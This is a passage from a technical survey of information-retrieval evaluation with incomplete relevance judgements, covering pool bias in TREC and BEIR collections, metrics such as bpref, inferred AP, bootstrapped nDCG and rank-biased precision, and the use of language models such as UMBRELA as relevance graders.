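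ANCE went from 0.002 behind BM25 to 0.067 ahead. ANCE and ColBERT also overtook docT5query. In all, three of the 36 pairs of systems changed order, and ANCE and ColBERT tied to three decimal places. The reranked system stayed first, and BM25 still beat TAS-B by a wide margin.

Hole@10 doesn't show how many points a system is missing. TAS-B had more than twice as many unjudged results as ANCE but gained slightly less, so its unjudged results were probably relevant less often. TAS-B also tended to return very short documents, and the median length of its top results was ten words, against 160 for ANCE.

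Short documents were a bigger problem than missing labels in Touché 2020, the BEIR dataset of arguments from debating websites. No neural system had beaten BM25 on it, and Thakur, Kamalloo and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Evaluation of Neural Retrieval Models on the Touché 2020 Argument Retrieval*, investigated whether missing labels explained this. The original organisers had pooled only the top five results from 12 runs, most of them based on word matching. Since nDCG@10 uses the top ten results, even a pooled run could have unlabelled documents at ranks six to ten.

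The corpus also contained many entries that weren't arguments, such as "Pass" or a note thanking an opponent. Thakur and colleagues therefore removed the titles and every document shorter than 20 words. Then they hired people with debating experience to grade 1,064 unlabelled results from six systems. About 78% were relevant, including 48% with the highest grade.

| System | Hole@10, original | nDCG@10, original | After cleaning | After cleaning and new labels |
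|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 61.6% | 0.367 | 0.467 | 0.785 |
| CITADEL+ | 60.2% | 0.339 | 0.362 | 0.703 |
| SPLADEv2 | 66.3% | 0.272 | 0.326 | 0.679 |
| DRAGON+ | 69.2% | 0.249 | 0.340 | 0.718 |
| Contriever | 71.4% | 0.205 | 0.303 | 0.650 |
| TAS-B | 77.8% | 0.162 | 0.306 | 0.682 |

The original scores were far too low for every system. On the cleaned corpus, the new labels added 0.318 to BM25's score and between 0.341 and 0.378 to the others. So the old labels had favoured BM25, but only slightly compared with the gaps. BM25's lead over the next-best system shrank from 0.105 to 0.067.

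The order of the neural systems was less stable. DRAGON+ moved from fourth to second overall, and TAS-B from last to fourth. Four of the 15 pairs of systems swapped order between the original scores and the final ones, two because of the corpus cleaning and two because of the new labels.

BM25's win on Touché was therefore real, at least by these assessors' standards. The assessors agreed with each other only modestly (0.31 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labellers), and the scores of TAS-B and SPLADEv2 differ by 0.003, so different labels could easily reverse the order of those two systems again.

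### When relevant documents exhaust the budget

The pool for TREC's 2021 Deep Learning Track included neural systems, but the corpus was much larger than the year before. According to *Overview of the TREC 2021 deep learning track*, the number of passages rose from 8.8 million to 138 million and the number of documents almost quadrupled, while the assessors had about as much time as in 2020.

Assessors judged the top ten results of every submitted run. Software then used the labels so far to choose other documents that were likely to be relevant. This had worked in earlier years, but in 2021 the budget ran out too soon. In *Too many Relevants* (2022), Voorhees and colleagues concluded that the collection is therefore not reusable, meaning it can't fairly score systems that weren't in the pool. They also found that the usual tools for checking a collection's quality fail here because they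 depend on systems' scores. As a provisional remedy, they suggested defining "relevant" more carefully, so that it reflects how systems ought to rank documents.

In *Recall Aspects of Transformers for Text Ranking*, Rau and Kamps show where the judging stopped by counting the judged passages in the results of BM25 and a neural reranker in both years. Here "relevant" includes the lowest positive grade.

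| | 2020, top 10 | 2020, top 100 | 2021, top 10 | 2021, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25: unjudged | 3.3% | 51.4% | 9.1% | 56.3% |
| BM25: relevant, as a share of judged | 58.6% | 44.3% | 72.6% | 68.1% |
| Reranker: unjudged | 2.8% | 44.0% | 0% | 69.8% |
| Reranker: relevant, as a share of judged | 73.7% | 53.1% | 70.6% | 74.7% |

In 2020, the share of judged passages that were relevant fell further down the lists, which suggests the assessors were starting to run out of relevant passages. In 2021, that share hardly fell for BM25 and rose slightly for the reranker. With 70% of the reranker's top 100 unjudged, many relevant passages must have been missed. But the unjudged passages were probably relevant less often than the judged ones, because the software had picked the most promising passages for judging first.

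Rau and Kamps also submitted a run that left out the 100 passages BM25 ranked highest for each query. It still scored 0.51 in nDCG@10, against 0.60 for the same reranker working on those 100 passages, and 43% of its top ten were highly or perfectly relevant. So word matching had ranked many good passages below the top 100. This run was in the pool, so assessors judged its whole top ten. A similar system built a year later would have been scored using only the labels that already existed.

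### The collection that held up

The older TREC collections are more encouraging. In 1998 Justin Zobel tested several of them by scoring each run without the relevant documents that no other run had contributed to the pool. Scores changed by an average of 0.5% on TREC-5 and 2.2% on TREC-3. Zobel also estimated that pooling had missed many relevant documents, especially for topics that had a lot of them, but the gaps affected the systems about equally.

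Zobel could only use runs from the 1990s, and many researchers doubted that labels from that decade would be fair to neural systems. In 2022, Voorhees and colleagues tested this on the deeply pooled TREC-8. They produced two new BM25 runs and three neural ones: a reranker, an embedding model and a system that learns how to weight words. They pooled the top 50 results of these five runs together with 52 old runs that had never been in a pool, and TREC assessors judged the documents that had no label yet.

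Of 3,842 newly judged documents, 158 were relevant, adding about 3% to the 4,728 already known. The assessors found no new relevant documents for 18 of the 50 topics. No run returned more than 23 of the new relevant documents across its top 100 lists, or about one for every two topics.

The order of all 134 runs hardly changed. Kendall's tau between the old and new orders was 0.993 for mean average precision and 0.999 for precision@10. nDCG@10 wasn't reported, but precision@10 is computed from the same ten results. Rankings on single topics could change more. On one topic that had 28 known relevant documents, the assessors found four more, and the reranker climbed 53 places although its score rose only from 0.002 to 0.019.

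The neural runs were weak by later standards. Voorhees and colleagues trained the models on MS MARCO without tuning them for news articles, and two of the three scored below BM25. Better systems might have found more unlabelled relevant documents. Voorhees and colleagues think this is unlikely to matter, because a system is scored unfairly only if, on many topics, it ranks many such documents above most of the known relevant ones. The argument is plausible for TREC-8, where the known relevant documents are numerous and varied, but it would fail for a collection like MS MARCO.

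They also tested how much TREC-8 depended on its manual runs, the searches in which people had intervened. They removed the 1,131 relevant documents that only manual runs had contributed, then added new pools that included the neural runs. The new pools recovered fewer than 100 of the removed documents, so neural systems of that generation couldn't replace the people. The embedding model found 50 of them and one of the BM25 runs found only two, so embeddings did reach some documents that word matching missed.

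Even without those documents, tau with the original order was 0.996 for precision@10 and 0.982 for mean average precision. Most automatic runs hadn't returned the lost documents in their top 100, and the manual runs were good enough to stay ahead without them. A high tau across many runs doesn't guarantee a fair score for an unusual one. Only three of the 134 runs were neural, so even large errors in their scores would have had little effect on tau.

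### Why some pools fail

TREC's 2005 news collection, which had the unusual Sabir run, shows that a pool can fail even when it doesn't look shallow. The organisers pooled 50 varied runs to a depth of 55. They had already used the same 50 topics on a collection half the size, so the two sets of labels can be compared. On average, a word from the topic's title appeared in 59% of the known relevant documents in the smaller collection and 72% in the larger one. The figure rose for 48 of the 50 topics.

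Articles containing the title words had probably filled the first 55 places and crowded out the rest, since relevant articles are unlikely to have changed their vocabulary that much. A depth that is adequate for half a million documents may be too shallow for a million. The effect was probably stronger in TREC's 2004 and 2005 web collections, which had 25 million pages and where a title word appeared in about 89% of the known relevant documents.

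The more relevant documents a topic has, the deeper its pool has to be. TREC-8's topic authors ran trial searches and tried to choose topics without too many relevant documents, and only 5% of the documents in the TREC-8 pools were relevant. In the 2021 passage labels that Rau and Kamps examined, 60% of passages had some relevance, up from 32% in 2020. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because software that seeks out relevant documents raises the share. But a pool in which most documents are relevant has almost certainly left out many other relevant ones.

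Rassin and colleagues measured such a shortfall directly. For 23 of their queries, they pooled the top 20 results from each of 12 systems and found 346 relevant passages. Their own method, which followed Wikipedia's links, had found 990. The pool added only 35 passages to those, so it contained about a third of the 1,025 known. They estimated that pooling the top 100 results instead would have raised this share to about 60%.

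The share of relevant documents that are unlabelled can also differ between tasks in the same benchmark. In *OBLIQ-Bench*, pooling raised the mean number of relevant items per query by 42% for tweets, 11% for a set of chatbot errors and 6% for mathematics problems.

Variety among the pooled runs helps, but it can be hard to judge from the pool alone. On the 2005 web collection, removing the documents that only one team had contributed lowered that team's scores by just 3.9% on average, but most of the runs searched for the title words, so each run's results were also in the others' lists. A system with a different approach might have lost much more. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* found the same dependence on overlap. When it left one family of models out of the pool, ten pairs of systems swapped ranks on TREC-COVID but none did on NQ, where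 different families returned more of the same documents.

Newer collections can be reliable too. *ProSearch* (2026), a benchmark for finding passages in laboratory protocols, sampled 300 queries and judged every unlabelled result in the top tens of 19 retrieval systems. Only 1.86% of these results were relevant. Adding the new labels raised mean nDCG@10 by 0.025 and barely changed the order of the systems (the Spearman correlation, another measure of rank agreement with a maximum of 1, was 0.984). *NeuCLIRBench* (2025), a collection for searching across languages, included at least the top 20 results of every participating run in its judging pools, so none of these runs has unlabelled results when scored by nDCG@20. Systems built afterwards may still return unlabelled documents in their top 20.

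Pool bias usually lowers the score of the system that wasn't in the pool. If a new system beats one from the pool, the missing labels probably understate its lead. If the new system ties or loses, and has many more unjudged results than its rival, the comparison isn't settled until someone judges those results. For example, before the extra judging on TREC-COVID, ANCE was 0.002 behind BM25 with more than twice as many unjudged results.

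## Can a different metric make up for missing labels?

Judging ANCE's unlabelled results settled its comparison with BM25, but each new system requires paying for fresh judgements. A metric that stayed reliable despite missing labels would be cheaper, and researchers have proposed several candidates. Most work well when labels are missing at random, but they are much less reliable when one system's results include more unlabelled documents than another's, as often happens with a new kind of system.

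### Scoring only the judged documents

Buckley and Voorhees (2004), in *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*, proposed bpref, short for binary preference. Unjudged documents have no effect on it. A system loses points only when it ranks a document that assessors judged irrelevant above one they judged relevant. If a query has R known relevant documents, then

bpref = (1 / R) × Σ (1 − n(r) / R)

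The sum covers each known relevant document r that the system returned, and n(r) is the number of judged irrelevant documents ranked above it, capped at R. With R = 4, a relevant document with one judged irrelevant document above it adds 0.75 to the sum, and one with four or more adds nothing. The score is coarse when R is 1 or 2, so Buckley and Voorhees used a variant, bpref-10, which replaces R with R + 10 inside the brackets.

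They tested bpref-10 on three TREC collections with between 73 and 124 runs each. They deleted labels at random in 16 steps, until 1% remained, and at each step compared the ranking of the runs with the ranking under the full set of labels. On TREC-8, Kendall's tau for bpref-10 stayed above 0.9 until only 25% of the labels remained. On a noisier collection of 1.7 million web pages, it stayed above 0.9 until 50% remained. Tau fell sooner for mean average precision. For precision@10, it dropped early and then levelled off, and on the web collection it was slightly higher than for bpref-10 once 40% or fewer of the labels remained.

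The average bpref-10 score also rose only slowly as labels were removed, while the other metrics' averages fell. A mean bpref-10 score over topics is therefore less biased towards those with the most complete labels.

Even when the labels are complete, bpref can reward an improvement far down the ranking as much as one at the top, although someone reading the first page of results would notice only the one at the top. In *Metrics, Statistics, Tests*, Sakai considers a query with 500 known relevant documents and 500 judged irrelevant ones. Moving a relevant document from rank 2 to rank 1 raises its term in the bpref sum by 0.002, and so does moving one from rank 100 to rank 99. In average precision, the first move can double the document's contribution, from 0.5 to 1, while the second has little effect.

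Sakai prefers condensed lists. The program deletes every unjudged document from a system's results, moves the others up to close the gaps, and computes an ordinary metric on what is left:

condensed nDCG = Σ gain(i′) / log₂(i′ + 1) / ideal DCG

Here i′ is a document's rank after the deletions. A relevant document at rank 8 with five unjudged documents above it moves up to rank 3, so its discount rises from 0.315 to 0.5, while the ideal list doesn't change.

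Condensed lists do well when labels are missing at random. Researchers deleted 90% of the labels from two TREC data sets and two from NTCIR, a similar evaluation exercise based in Japan. The condensed versions of nDCG and average precision were consistently among the metrics that best preserved the original order of 30 runs. Bpref was less dependable. On the Chinese data, 39 pairs of systems differed significantly under bpref with the reduced labels, but 10 of those differences weren't significant with the full set.

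Ignoring unjudged documents is fair only if they are relevant about as often as judged documents at similar ranks. Buckley and Voorhees give nearly the same condition for bpref. For a given system and rank, a document's chance of being in the pool must not depend on whether it is relevant. They warned that a good and sufficiently novel system might violate this condition, and wanted more research before anyone relied on bpref to score such systems.

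Later work justified the warning. Sakai reports that standard metrics tend to underrate systems from outside the pool, while condensed lists tend to overrate them because a new system returns many unjudged documents, and deleting these moves its known relevant documents up. In Sakai's 2009 experiments, which used fewer pooled runs or shallower pools, condensed metrics were no longer consistently better than the originals, although condensed average precision still generally beat bpref.

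### Estimating from a random sample

Another approach is to have assessors judge a random sample of the pool, then use a formula to estimate what the score would have been if they had judged all of it. Yilmaz and Aslam do this for average precision in *Inferred AP*. Average precision averages the precision at the rank of each known relevant document, using zero for relevant documents the system missed.

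Average precision can also be described as the expected result of a small experiment. Pick a relevant document at random and note its rank, k. Then pick a rank from 1 to k at random, and record a 1 if the document there is relevant and a 0 if it isn't. One time in k, the second pick lands on the relevant document itself. Otherwise it lands on something higher up, whose chance of being relevant can be estimated from the sample:

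expected precision at k = 1/k + (m/k) × rel / (rel + irrel)

Here, m is the number of pooled documents above rank k. Assessors judged a sample of these and found rel relevant and irrel irrelevant. Suppose a relevant document is at rank 5, three of the four documents above it are in the pool, and assessors judged two of those three and found one relevant. The estimate is 1/5 + 3/5 × 1/2, or 0.5. Yilmaz and Aslam also add a small constant to the counts so that the formula still works when assessors judged no documents above rank k.

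They compared inferred average precision with bpref-10 on random samples of the TREC-8 labels. The target was average precision with all the labels.

| Labels kept | Tau, inferred AP | Tau, bpref-10 | Typical error, inferred AP | Typical error, bpref-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.920 | 0.899 | 0.019 | 0.070 |
| 10% | 0.885 | 0.876 | 0.027 | 0.148 |
| 5% | 0.843 | 0.807 | 0.046 | 0.197 |

The root mean square errors make bpref look worse than it is, because Buckley and Voorhees didn't design it to estimate average precision. The difference in tau is modest. But an estimate close to the true score is useful in itself, and inferred average precision had an error of only 0.019 with 30% of the labels.

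The method requires a record of which documents were in the pool, including those that nobody judged. It also counts every document outside the pool as irrelevant, so a system gets no credit for finding relevant documents that the pool missed. Fröbe and colleagues conclude that this kind of inference doesn't really work for later systems, because a document that had no chance of entering the sample has no sampling probability.

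### Drawing the missing grades at random

Fröbe and colleagues developed bootstrapped nDCG for systems that did not contribute to the judgment pool. The method gives each unjudged document in the top ten a randomly drawn grade, computes nDCG@10, and repeats this 1,000 times. The most frequent score is the estimate, and the spread of the scores indicates how uncertain it is.

The probability for each draw can be the share of relevant documents in the pool, the share in the system's own judged results, or the average of the two. If 20% of the pool is relevant and 60% of the system's judged results are, the average gives each unjudged document a 40% chance of being relevant.

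Adding the drawn grades to the labels could change the ideal list, and the score would then no longer be comparable with other systems' scores. To keep the ideal DCG the same, the program instead borrows each grade from a labelled document that the system didn't return. If no document with that grade is left, it uses the next lower grade available, or zero if there is none.

Fröbe and colleagues tried the method on TREC-COVID, using the extra judgements described in the previous section as the truth. They reran three of the neural systems, so some figures differ from the earlier table. For comparison, they added the best run from the first round of TREC-COVID, whose top ten results had all been judged.

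| System | Unjudged in top 10 | Ordinary nDCG@10 | Condensed | Bootstrapped | After judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANCE | 22.4% | 0.652 | 0.772 | 0.747 | 0.735 |
| ColBERT | 17.2% | 0.680 | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.734 |
| Best first-round run | 0% | 0.679 | 0.679 | 0.679 | 0.679 |
| TAS-B | 41.0% | 0.481 | 0.705 | 0.633 | 0.555 |

Ordinary scoring ranks ANCE below the first-round run, although ANCE is better. Using condensed lists corrects that mistake but ranks TAS-B above the first-round run, although TAS-B is much worse. Only the bootstrapped scores put all four runs in the right order.

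Fröbe and colleagues say their method gave the best estimate in every case, but their figures for TAS-B don't support this. Its ordinary score was 0.074 too low and its bootstrapped score was 0.078 too high. On topics where between a quarter and a half of TAS-B's results were unjudged, the ordinary score was exactly right at 0.597, while the bootstrapped score was 0.847. TAS-B's unjudged results were relevant much less often than its judged ones, so the judged results were a poor basis for estimating the unjudged ones.

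They also simulated new systems on three other collections by removing the documents that only one group had contributed to the top tens. Averaged over the three, Kendall's tau with the true order was 0.80 for ordinary nDCG@10, 0.77 for condensed lists and 0.83 for bootstrapping. On ClueWeb09, ordinary nDCG@10 did best, at 0.82, against 0.61 for condensed lists and 0.72 for bootstrapping. So the average gain from bootstrapping was small, and a researcher with a new collection couldn't count on it.

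### The two systems again

In the earlier example, system A returns ten relevant documents, but only the one at rank 3 has a label. System B returns two labelled relevant documents, then eight that were judged irrelevant.

When the program condenses A's list, only the labelled document remains, and it moves to rank 1. Condensed nDCG@10 is therefore 1 / 2.562, or 0.390. Under bpref, A gets full credit for one of the four known relevant documents and B for two. The last two columns below show the expected scores if the four labelled documents were drawn at random from the 40 relevant ones.

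| Metric | A, actual labels | B, actual labels | A, random labels | B, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nDCG@10 | 0.195 | 0.637 | 0.177 | 0.064 |
| Condensed nDCG@10 | 0.390 | 0.637 | 0.345 | 0.077 |
| bpref | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

With the actual labels, B scores higher than A on all three metrics, even though B is the worse system. With random labels, A scores higher on all three on average. Inferred average precision also ranks B above A with the actual labels. If A's unjudged results are outside the pool, A scores 0.083 and B scores 0.50.

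Bootstrapping can correctly rank A above B here. A's only judged result is relevant, so an estimate based on A's results alone would treat everything it returns as relevant. With odds averaged between the run and the pool, and grades drawn from the top of the list down, A's most frequent score is 1.000. But this depends on a single label. If the odds came from the pool alone, and a tenth of the pool was relevant, A's most frequent score would be 0.195, and B would win again. B has no unjudged results, so its score stays at 0.637 whatever the odds, although its true score is 0.359.

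### Reporting a range

A researcher can also report the lowest and highest scores that the missing labels allow, without guessing what those labels are. This is easiest with precision@10. System A has one result labelled relevant and nine unlabelled ones, so its precision lies between 0.1 and 1.0. System B's is exactly 0.2. The ranges overlap, so we can't tell from the four labels which system is better.

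The width of a precision@10 range equals Hole@10, the share of the top ten results that are unjudged. Reporting precision@10 and Hole@10 together therefore gives the full range.

Rank-biased precision (RBP), introduced by Moffat and Zobel (2008), in *Rank-biased precision for measurement of retrieval effectiveness*, takes the order of the results into account and still allows exact ranges. It models a reader who starts at the top and, after each result, goes on to the next with a fixed probability p, called persistence:

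RBP = (1 − p) × Σ gain(i) × p^(i − 1)

Gains run from 0 to 1, so an unjudged document at rank i could add at most its weight, (1 − p) × p^(i − 1). The weights of all ranks add up to 1, so everything below rank 10 could add at most p^10. The residual is the sum of these maximum additions, and the true score lies between the known score and the known score plus the residual.

With p = 0.8, the reader looks at five results on average. A's labelled document at rank 3 contributes 0.2 × 0.64, or 0.128. Its nine unjudged results could add at most 0.765, and results below rank 10 could add at most 0.107, so A's score is between 0.128 and 1.0. B scores 0.36 for its first two results and could gain at most 0.107 from results below rank 10, so its score is between 0.36 and 0.47.

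nDCG@10 doesn't allow such a simple range, because unlabelled relevant documents can also change the ideal list. With the ideal list held fixed, B's range would be the single value 0.637, which misses its true score. A safe lower limit, as Fröbe and colleagues point out, has to assume that the ideal list is full of documents with the highest grade.

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision@10 | 0.10 to 1.00 | 0.20 |
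| RBP, p = 0.8 | 0.128 to 1.00 | 0.36 to 0.47 |
| nDCG@10, ideal list fixed | 0.195 to 1.00 | 0.637 |
| nDCG@10, ideal list allowed to grow | 0.110 to 1.00 | 0.359 to 0.637 |

Ranges also show how much judging is still needed. If an assessor labelled A's first two results relevant, A's lowest possible precision would be 0.30 and its lowest possible RBP 0.488. Both are above B's highest possible scores, so A would beat B however the other seven unjudged results were labelled.

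Wide ranges leave many comparisons undecided, which is their main drawback. Fröbe and colleagues tested this topic by topic on ClueWeb12, a collection of 700 million web pages, declaring a winner only when a new run's whole nDCG@10 range was above or below the other run's score. With the ideal list fixed, 99.8% of the declared winners were correct, but the ranges recovered only 55% of the true orderings. Replacing the highest possible score with the 95th percentile of the bootstrapped scores raised the share recovered to 67%, and 99.0% of the declared winners were still correct. Intervals that use a language model's labels can be narrower still, but they need a sample of human labels to correct the model's errors.

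Park notes in *Uncertainty in Rank-Biased Precision* that researchers usually ignore RBP's uncertainty when they report a mean over queries. Averaging the lowest possible scores and the highest possible scores separately would give a valid range, but a pessimistic one, because it allows for every unjudged document being relevant on every query. Park instead works out the distribution of the uncertainty by assuming that each unjudged document has the same probability of being relevant. This is more informative, but the assumption would be wrong for TREC-COVID, where unjudged results from ANCE were probably relevant more often than those from TAS-B.

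RBP's range also depends on p. At 0.95, the top ten results carry only 40% of the weight, so the range is 0.6 wide even when all ten are judged, if nothing below them is. At 0.5, results below the top ten carry almost no weight, but the first result alone carries half.

Researchers disagree about whether RBP is a good substitute for nDCG. *Rank-Biased Precision Reloaded* (Ferro and Silvello, 2015) reproduced the original experiments and extended them to four collections. Sakai objects that RBP's highest possible score varies between queries. At p = 0.8, a perfect system scores 0.2 on a query with one relevant document and 0.89 on a query with ten, so queries with many relevant documents have more influence on the mean. In the 2009 tests with biased labels, Sakai also found RBP generally less robust than condensed average precision.

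Lu and colleagues, however, found that metrics like RBP ranked systems more consistently than nDCG and average precision when they changed how far down each list they scored. This is compatible with the earlier result, which concerns missing labels rather than scoring depth. Lu and colleagues recommend reporting a metric like RBP next to nDCG as a warning sign, even when nDCG measures what the researcher cares about. This seems sensible, since RBP's residual shows how much of a score is unknown and nDCG@10 doesn't.

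### Doing without the total number of relevant documents

Much of the trouble with nDCG's range comes from not knowing how many relevant documents exist. In their 2025 study, Schwartz and colleagues proposed a measure called T that doesn't need this number. If a system returns K documents, of which n are relevant, then

T = (1 − α) × n − α × (K − n) / K

The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much irrelevant results count against the system.

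To test it, they used queries with 2 to 15 known relevant documents from sources including MS MARCO, HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts) and abstracts of scientific papers. Four small embedding models retrieved documents for each query. GPT-4o-mini wrote an answer from the retrieved documents and graded it from 1 to 5 by comparing it with an answer based on all the relevant documents. A good retrieval measure should be high when the answer is good.

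T correlated with the answer grades about as well as the F measure, which combines precision and recall and so, unlike T, needs the total number of relevant documents. T did better than F on the abstracts and on single sentences from HotpotQA, and worse on MS MARCO. It also did better than nDCG in most conditions, but Schwartz and colleagues picked the best α for each subset of the data, an advantage nDCG didn't have. Even the best measure had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.60, depending on the data and the embedding model.

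For a fixed K, T is precision on a different scale. With K = 10 and α = 0.5, T = 5.5 × precision@10 − 0.5, so it ranks systems in the same order as precision@10. The two rankings can differ only when systems return different numbers of documents. T also has the same problem with missing labels. If unjudged documents count as irrelevant, A scores 0.05 and B scores 0.6, although A's true score is 5.0.

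Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to judge which retrieved documents are relevant, and suggest that a language model could do it. Predicting missing labels is an older idea than language models. In *Reliable Information Retrieval Evaluation With Incomplete and Biased Judgements* (2007), Buttcher, Clarke and colleagues trained software on the existing labels to label the other documents. This gave more accurate evaluations than bpref, especially when the human labels were plentiful but strongly biased against some systems.

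## How does a language model grade a search result?

A large language model can label documents without first learning from a collection's human labels, unlike the software that Buttcher and colleagues trained. A researcher gives the model a prompt containing an assessor's instructions, a query and a document, then records the grade it returns. This is usually called LLM-as-judge, and a model used this way is a model grader.

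One widely used prompt comes from UMBRELA, an open-source tool that Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) built at the University of Waterloo with a researcher at Microsoft.

### One judgement, from prompt to score

The prompt has two blanks, one for the query and one for the text of a passage. The rest is the same every time. It begins with four grades, which closely follow those that TREC's assessors used in the Deep Learning Track:

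| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The passage has nothing to do with the query |
| 1 | It seems related but doesn't answer the query |
| 2 | It has some answer, but an unclear one or one buried in other material |
| 3 | It is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer |

The prompt then splits the decision into steps. The model should consider what the searcher probably wanted, measure how well the passage matches that intent (M), measure how trustworthy the passage is (T), and weigh the two to reach a final grade (O). It should return only that grade, as a whole number. Upadhyay and colleagues sent the prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o with the temperature at 0, so that the model would produce its most likely output.

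Because M and T don't appear in the output, nobody can check whether the model worked them out, or which of them lowered a grade. The prompt doesn't define trustworthiness. It also supplies no author or web address, so the model can judge trustworthiness only from the wording of the passage.

Suppose the query is "how often do black bears attack people" and a system returns three invented passages:

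1. "Black bears eat berries, roots and insects. Adult males can weigh over 200 kilograms."
2. "Black bear attacks are rare here. They injure about three people a year."
3. "The campground has 40 pitches and a shop. Dogs must stay on a lead. The area has had two black bear attacks since 2015."

By the definitions, the first passage deserves a 1, the second a 3 and the third a 2. The program saves each grade with the identifiers of its query and passage, in the same kind of file as human labels, and the scoring software computes nDCG@10 as usual. With the grade as the gain:

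DCG@10 = 1 × 1.000 + 3 × 0.631 + 2 × 0.500 = 3.893

ideal DCG@10 = 3 × 1.000 + 2 × 0.631 + 1 × 0.500 = 4.762

nDCG@10 = 3.893 / 4.762 = 0.82

If the only label had been a human assessor's 2 for the third passage, the score would have been 0.50.

A single doubtful grade can change the score a lot. After its definitions, the UMBRELA prompt adds that grade 3 is for a passage that "only and entirely refers to the topic". The first passage is entirely about black bears but doesn't answer the question. It gets a 1 under the definitions, but a model that treats black bears as the topic could give it a 3 under this added instruction. The system's list would then be in the ideal order, and its score would rise from 0.82 to 1.00.

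The ideal list also has to include passages that other systems found. If a model grades only one system's results, a system that returns only grade-1 passages gets a perfect score, because reordering its list can't improve the score. If another system had found one more grade-3 passage about bear attacks, the score of 0.82 would fall to 0.62. Researchers therefore still pool results from several systems before grading.

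### How Microsoft chose its prompts

UMBRELA reproduces a method that Thomas, Spielman and colleagues developed for Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and described in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (2023). Search companies usually pay labellers to guess what a searcher wanted. If the labellers misunderstand searchers in a consistent way, buying more labels from them doesn't help. For example, some people type a query just to reach a particular website, and a labeller who doesn't realise this gives the site no credit.

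Thomas and colleagues instead collected judgements from the people who had made the searches, including Microsoft staff and members of the public. This gave them about 2.5 million pairs of results, in about ten languages, in which the searcher had rated one result above the other. They measured how often each prompt's labels put the searcher's preferred result first, and used the prompt that did best.

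They also ran an experiment on public data, using 3,000 query-document pairs from TREC's 2004 Robust Track and an in-house version of GPT-4. They made 32 versions of the prompt by switching five features on and off, then compared the labels from each version with those of TREC's assessors. Asking for separate scores for topical match and trustworthiness helped most, raising Cohen's kappa by 0.21 on average. Telling the model that it was a search quality rater lowered kappa by 0.04, and asking it to simulate five raters lowered it by 0.13.

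UMBRELA's prompt takes its steps from this work, but it describes what the searcher needed with only the query. The best prompt in the earlier work's public experiment also included TREC's longer description and narrative of that need. It had the model write down its scores for match and trust before the final grade, so a person could inspect them.

Small changes in wording mattered too. When Thomas and colleagues paraphrased their best prompt 42 times, kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.72, and they couldn't tell from the wording which versions would do well. They therefore tried many versions against trusted labels. To check that this wasn't luck, they picked the best paraphrase on half the documents and tested it on the other half. The chosen paraphrase beat the original prompt in 989 of 1,000 random splits.

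According to Thomas and colleagues, Bing had used model labels for most of its offline measurements since late 2022, alongside expert human labellers. They compared the options with a typical crowd worker, meaning someone paid online with minimal training:

| Labeller | Accuracy | Labels per unit of time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft employees | +24% | 1/100 | 8 times |
| Best crowd workers | +19% | 1/15 | 5 times |
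| Typical crowd workers | baseline | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | +28% | 10 times | 1/20 |

Accuracy here means agreement with the original searchers. The figures come from Microsoft's private data and prompts, so outsiders can't reproduce them.

Bing also had trained assessors relabel a sample of the model's recent labels every week, and a team investigated any change in how often the assessors' labels differed from the model's. Large changes were rare, and the team sided with the model as often as with the assessors. The system regularly regraded a fixed set of queries, so an unexpected shift in those grades would show a problem with the grader.

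Thomas and colleagues released no reusable software, so Upadhyay and colleagues built UMBRELA. Nick Craswell of Microsoft worked on both papers, so the two teams weren't fully independent. In *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (2025), other researchers reused the prompt unchanged with large and small open models.

### Single passages, pairs, lists and criteria

UMBRELA is a pointwise grader, meaning the model receives one passage at a time. Each grade is independent of the other passages, so a researcher can add a passage later without regrading the rest.

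A pointwise grader can also be much simpler than UMBRELA. In *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) turned eight existing rerankers into graders that label a passage relevant or irrelevant. Some already produced the word "true" or "false" for each passage. For the others, they chose a minimum score for relevance using one year's TREC labels and applied it to another year's data. The smallest reranker had 220 million parameters, which is very small for a language model. The rerankers that produced "true" or "false" matched or beat UMBRELA in roughly 40% to 50% of comparisons.

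In a pairwise design, the model receives two passages and picks the more relevant one. In *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods*, Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025) asked about each pair twice, once in each order, because a model may favour whichever passage comes first. If the answers conflicted, they recorded a tie. A passage's score was the number of comparisons it won.

Comparing passages in pairs can separate two that would both be graded 2, but counting wins doesn't show how good either one is. The best passage in a poor pool may win as often as the best in an excellent pool. nDCG@10 is calculated from a gain for every passage, so Arabzadeh and Clarke used a different metric that compares a system's ranking with the order implied by the wins. The model's choices between passages matched human judgements more often than the other methods, but UMBRELA's grades were better for ranking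 the retrieval systems.

A listwise design puts many passages into one prompt and has the model sort them or grade each one. *A Comparative Reproducibility Study of Jev and Leading Reranking Models* (2026) describes a reranking variant called setwise. The model picks only the best passage from a set, and a sorting algorithm builds the full order from repeated picks.

Grading passages in lists takes far fewer calls, but a passage's grade can depend on the others in the prompt. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) used a model to score passages in groups of ten, arranged to keep average passages away from outstanding ones that would lower their scores. The model also checked every passage against five yes-or-no criteria, to make scores comparable between queries.

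Criteria can also produce the grade itself. Farzi and Dietz (2025), in *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments*, used a separate call for each of four questions: how precisely the passage answers the query (exactness), how much of it is devoted to the query (coverage), whether it concerns the whole query rather than one word of it (topicality), and whether it gives useful background (contextual fit). Each answer is a grade from 0 to 3. A fifth call then gives the model the query, the passage and all four grades, and it returns the final label. Alternatively, a program adds up the four grades and converts the total:

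| Sum of the four grades | 0–4 | 5–6 | 7–9 | 10–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance label | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

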